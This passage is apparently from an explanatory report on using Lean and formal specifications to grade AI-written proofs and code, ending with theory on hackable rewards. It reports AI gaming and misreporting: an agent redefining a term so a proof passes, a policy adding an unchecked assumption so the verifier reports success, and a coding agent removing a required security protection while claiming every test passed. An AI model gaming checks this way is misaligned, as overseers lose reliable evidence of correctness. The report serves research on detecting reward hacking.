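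Other faults make a correct solution impossible. One problem is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, since b can be a + 2. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. When a is 1, a² + 1 is 2, and b should be 3. Lean calculates 9 − 12 as 0, so it gets 5 instead of 2. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false.

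The faults can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

### The software around the kernel

A grader also has to make sure that the kernel checked the intended theorem. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that could make it report success on a theorem that had never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug. A model can also change what a statement means without changing its text. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of redefining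 "greatest element of a set" to mean any element of the set.

Lwin's system therefore checks that the statement and the definitions it uses have not changed, and lists every axiom behind the proof. On some tasks, a second, independently written kernel repeats the check. On 100 software proofs, Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded on all of them under the benchmark's own rules, but on only 89 when Lwin allowed just Lean's three standard axioms. The model did not cause all 11 failures, because some of the extra axioms came from the benchmark's own files.

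AI agents can also introduce errors when they translate a large project. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler from another proof system to Lean. The first full audit found 1,091 propositions that had become "True". Lean can prove "True" immediately, so a count of completed proofs would have included them, although they established nothing about the compiler. The team repaired faults over several rounds of review.

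### Formal specifications for code

Proving a program correct requires a formal specification of what it should do. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write one for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the limits and at least one point to lie on each edge. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by drawing an enormous plot.

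A repair usually calls many existing functions, and verifying all of them would be impractical, so the agents summarised each one as an axiom and tested the axiom against the real function with random inputs. For a specification to pass its own checks, the correct program had to satisfy it, and the original faulty program and most mutants of the correct program had to fail it.

Ma and colleagues then measured how useful the specifications were to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from earlier in 2026:

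| What the model received | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The second and fourth rows are averages over three verification systems. When Ma and colleagues also required a proof that the program met the correct specification, the last figure fell only to 94.2%. By contrast, an AI auditor challenged nearly a third of the passing patches that the model had written from the issue alone, which reduced the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The auditor judged patches against the reference patch, so some of those it challenged may be valid alternatives, as in the earlier audits of SWE-bench.

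Writing the specification was the hard part. Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote itself passed an audit, and most failures came from leaving out part of the required behaviour. A program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong. A newer model might write better specifications, but proving that a program meets its specification would still not show that the specification is complete.

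Even the specifications that Ma and colleagues supply depend on assumptions that they could test but not prove: that the specification matches the issue, that the axioms are true of the real functions, and that the verified program behaves like the Python patch. They consider the translation between languages the weakest point for two of the three systems.

A policy rewarded for verified code may also try to bypass the proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a task whose specification no program could satisfy. The model detected this and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. A separate audit caught the assumption and gave a penalty instead of the reward. A policy that also writes the specification can write a trivial one that requires nothing. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for trivial specifications,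 because they could otherwise earn more than a serious attempt that fails to verify.

### Proving that tests are wrong

Formal methods can also prove that a grader has a fault. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for tests that a program can pass only by disobeying the task's description. In one task with such a test, a coding agent removed a security protection that the description required, and reported that every test passed.

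One AI agent turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the specification contradicts a test. If it does, no program can satisfy both.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. The best model detected 72.8% of the conflicts, and the most any model proved was 51.1%. The system also proved 8 of 22 known conflicts between descriptions and tests in recent GitHub projects.

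A valid Lean proof did not always mean that the translation was faithful. The researchers read 60 of the proved cases and judged 52 translations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced none to Lean's proof checking. Most came from the step that connects the specification to the tests.

SpecGuard can prove that some graders are broken, but it cannot prove that a grader has no exploits. When it reports "no conflict", it may still be impossible for a correct program to pass, and even if one can, wrong programs may pass too.

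### When one reward can stand in for another

There is also a general theorem about imperfect rewards, which people could mistake for a proof that every grader is exploitable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average total reward under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

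J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, the two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

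The proof treats a policy's average reward as a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in the weights raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

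The result is different for a finite list of policies. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only two rooms never scores a worse combination higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any finite list has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, which excludes lists whose policies differ along a single line.

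Applied to one task with verdicts of 0 and 1, the first theorem means that any error at all makes a grader hackable, provided that the grader and the truth each accept some responses and reject others. This includes false rejections, as two pairs of policies show:

| Grader's fault | Policy | Correct and accepted | Misjudged | Wrong and rejected | Average reward | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
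| Accepts a wrong answer | A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Accepts a wrong answer | B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Rejects a right answer | C | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 70% |
| Rejects a right answer | D | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The first grader prefers B to A and the second prefers D to C, although B and D are right less often. Only the first has an exploit; the second might reject a correct fraction because a full stop follows it. The theorem classifies both graders as hackable, so we cannot use it to identify which graders a policy could exploit.

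The theorem also does not show that every grader is imperfect. A checker that has passed an exhaustive test on AIME answers ranks policies exactly by their true accuracy, as long as the reference answers are right and the policies give only whole numbers in the tested range. The theorem may not apply to the policies that a particular language model can represent, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so its policies probably do not contain an open set.

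For a hackable grader, the theorem shows only that the grader ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer wants to know. It calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. By this definition, a grader that only makes false rejections is not hackable as long as it accepts some right answer to every problem, because a policy that earns every reward is then always right. A grader that accepts one wrong answer to every problem would still count as hackable, even if training were very unlikely to find those answers.
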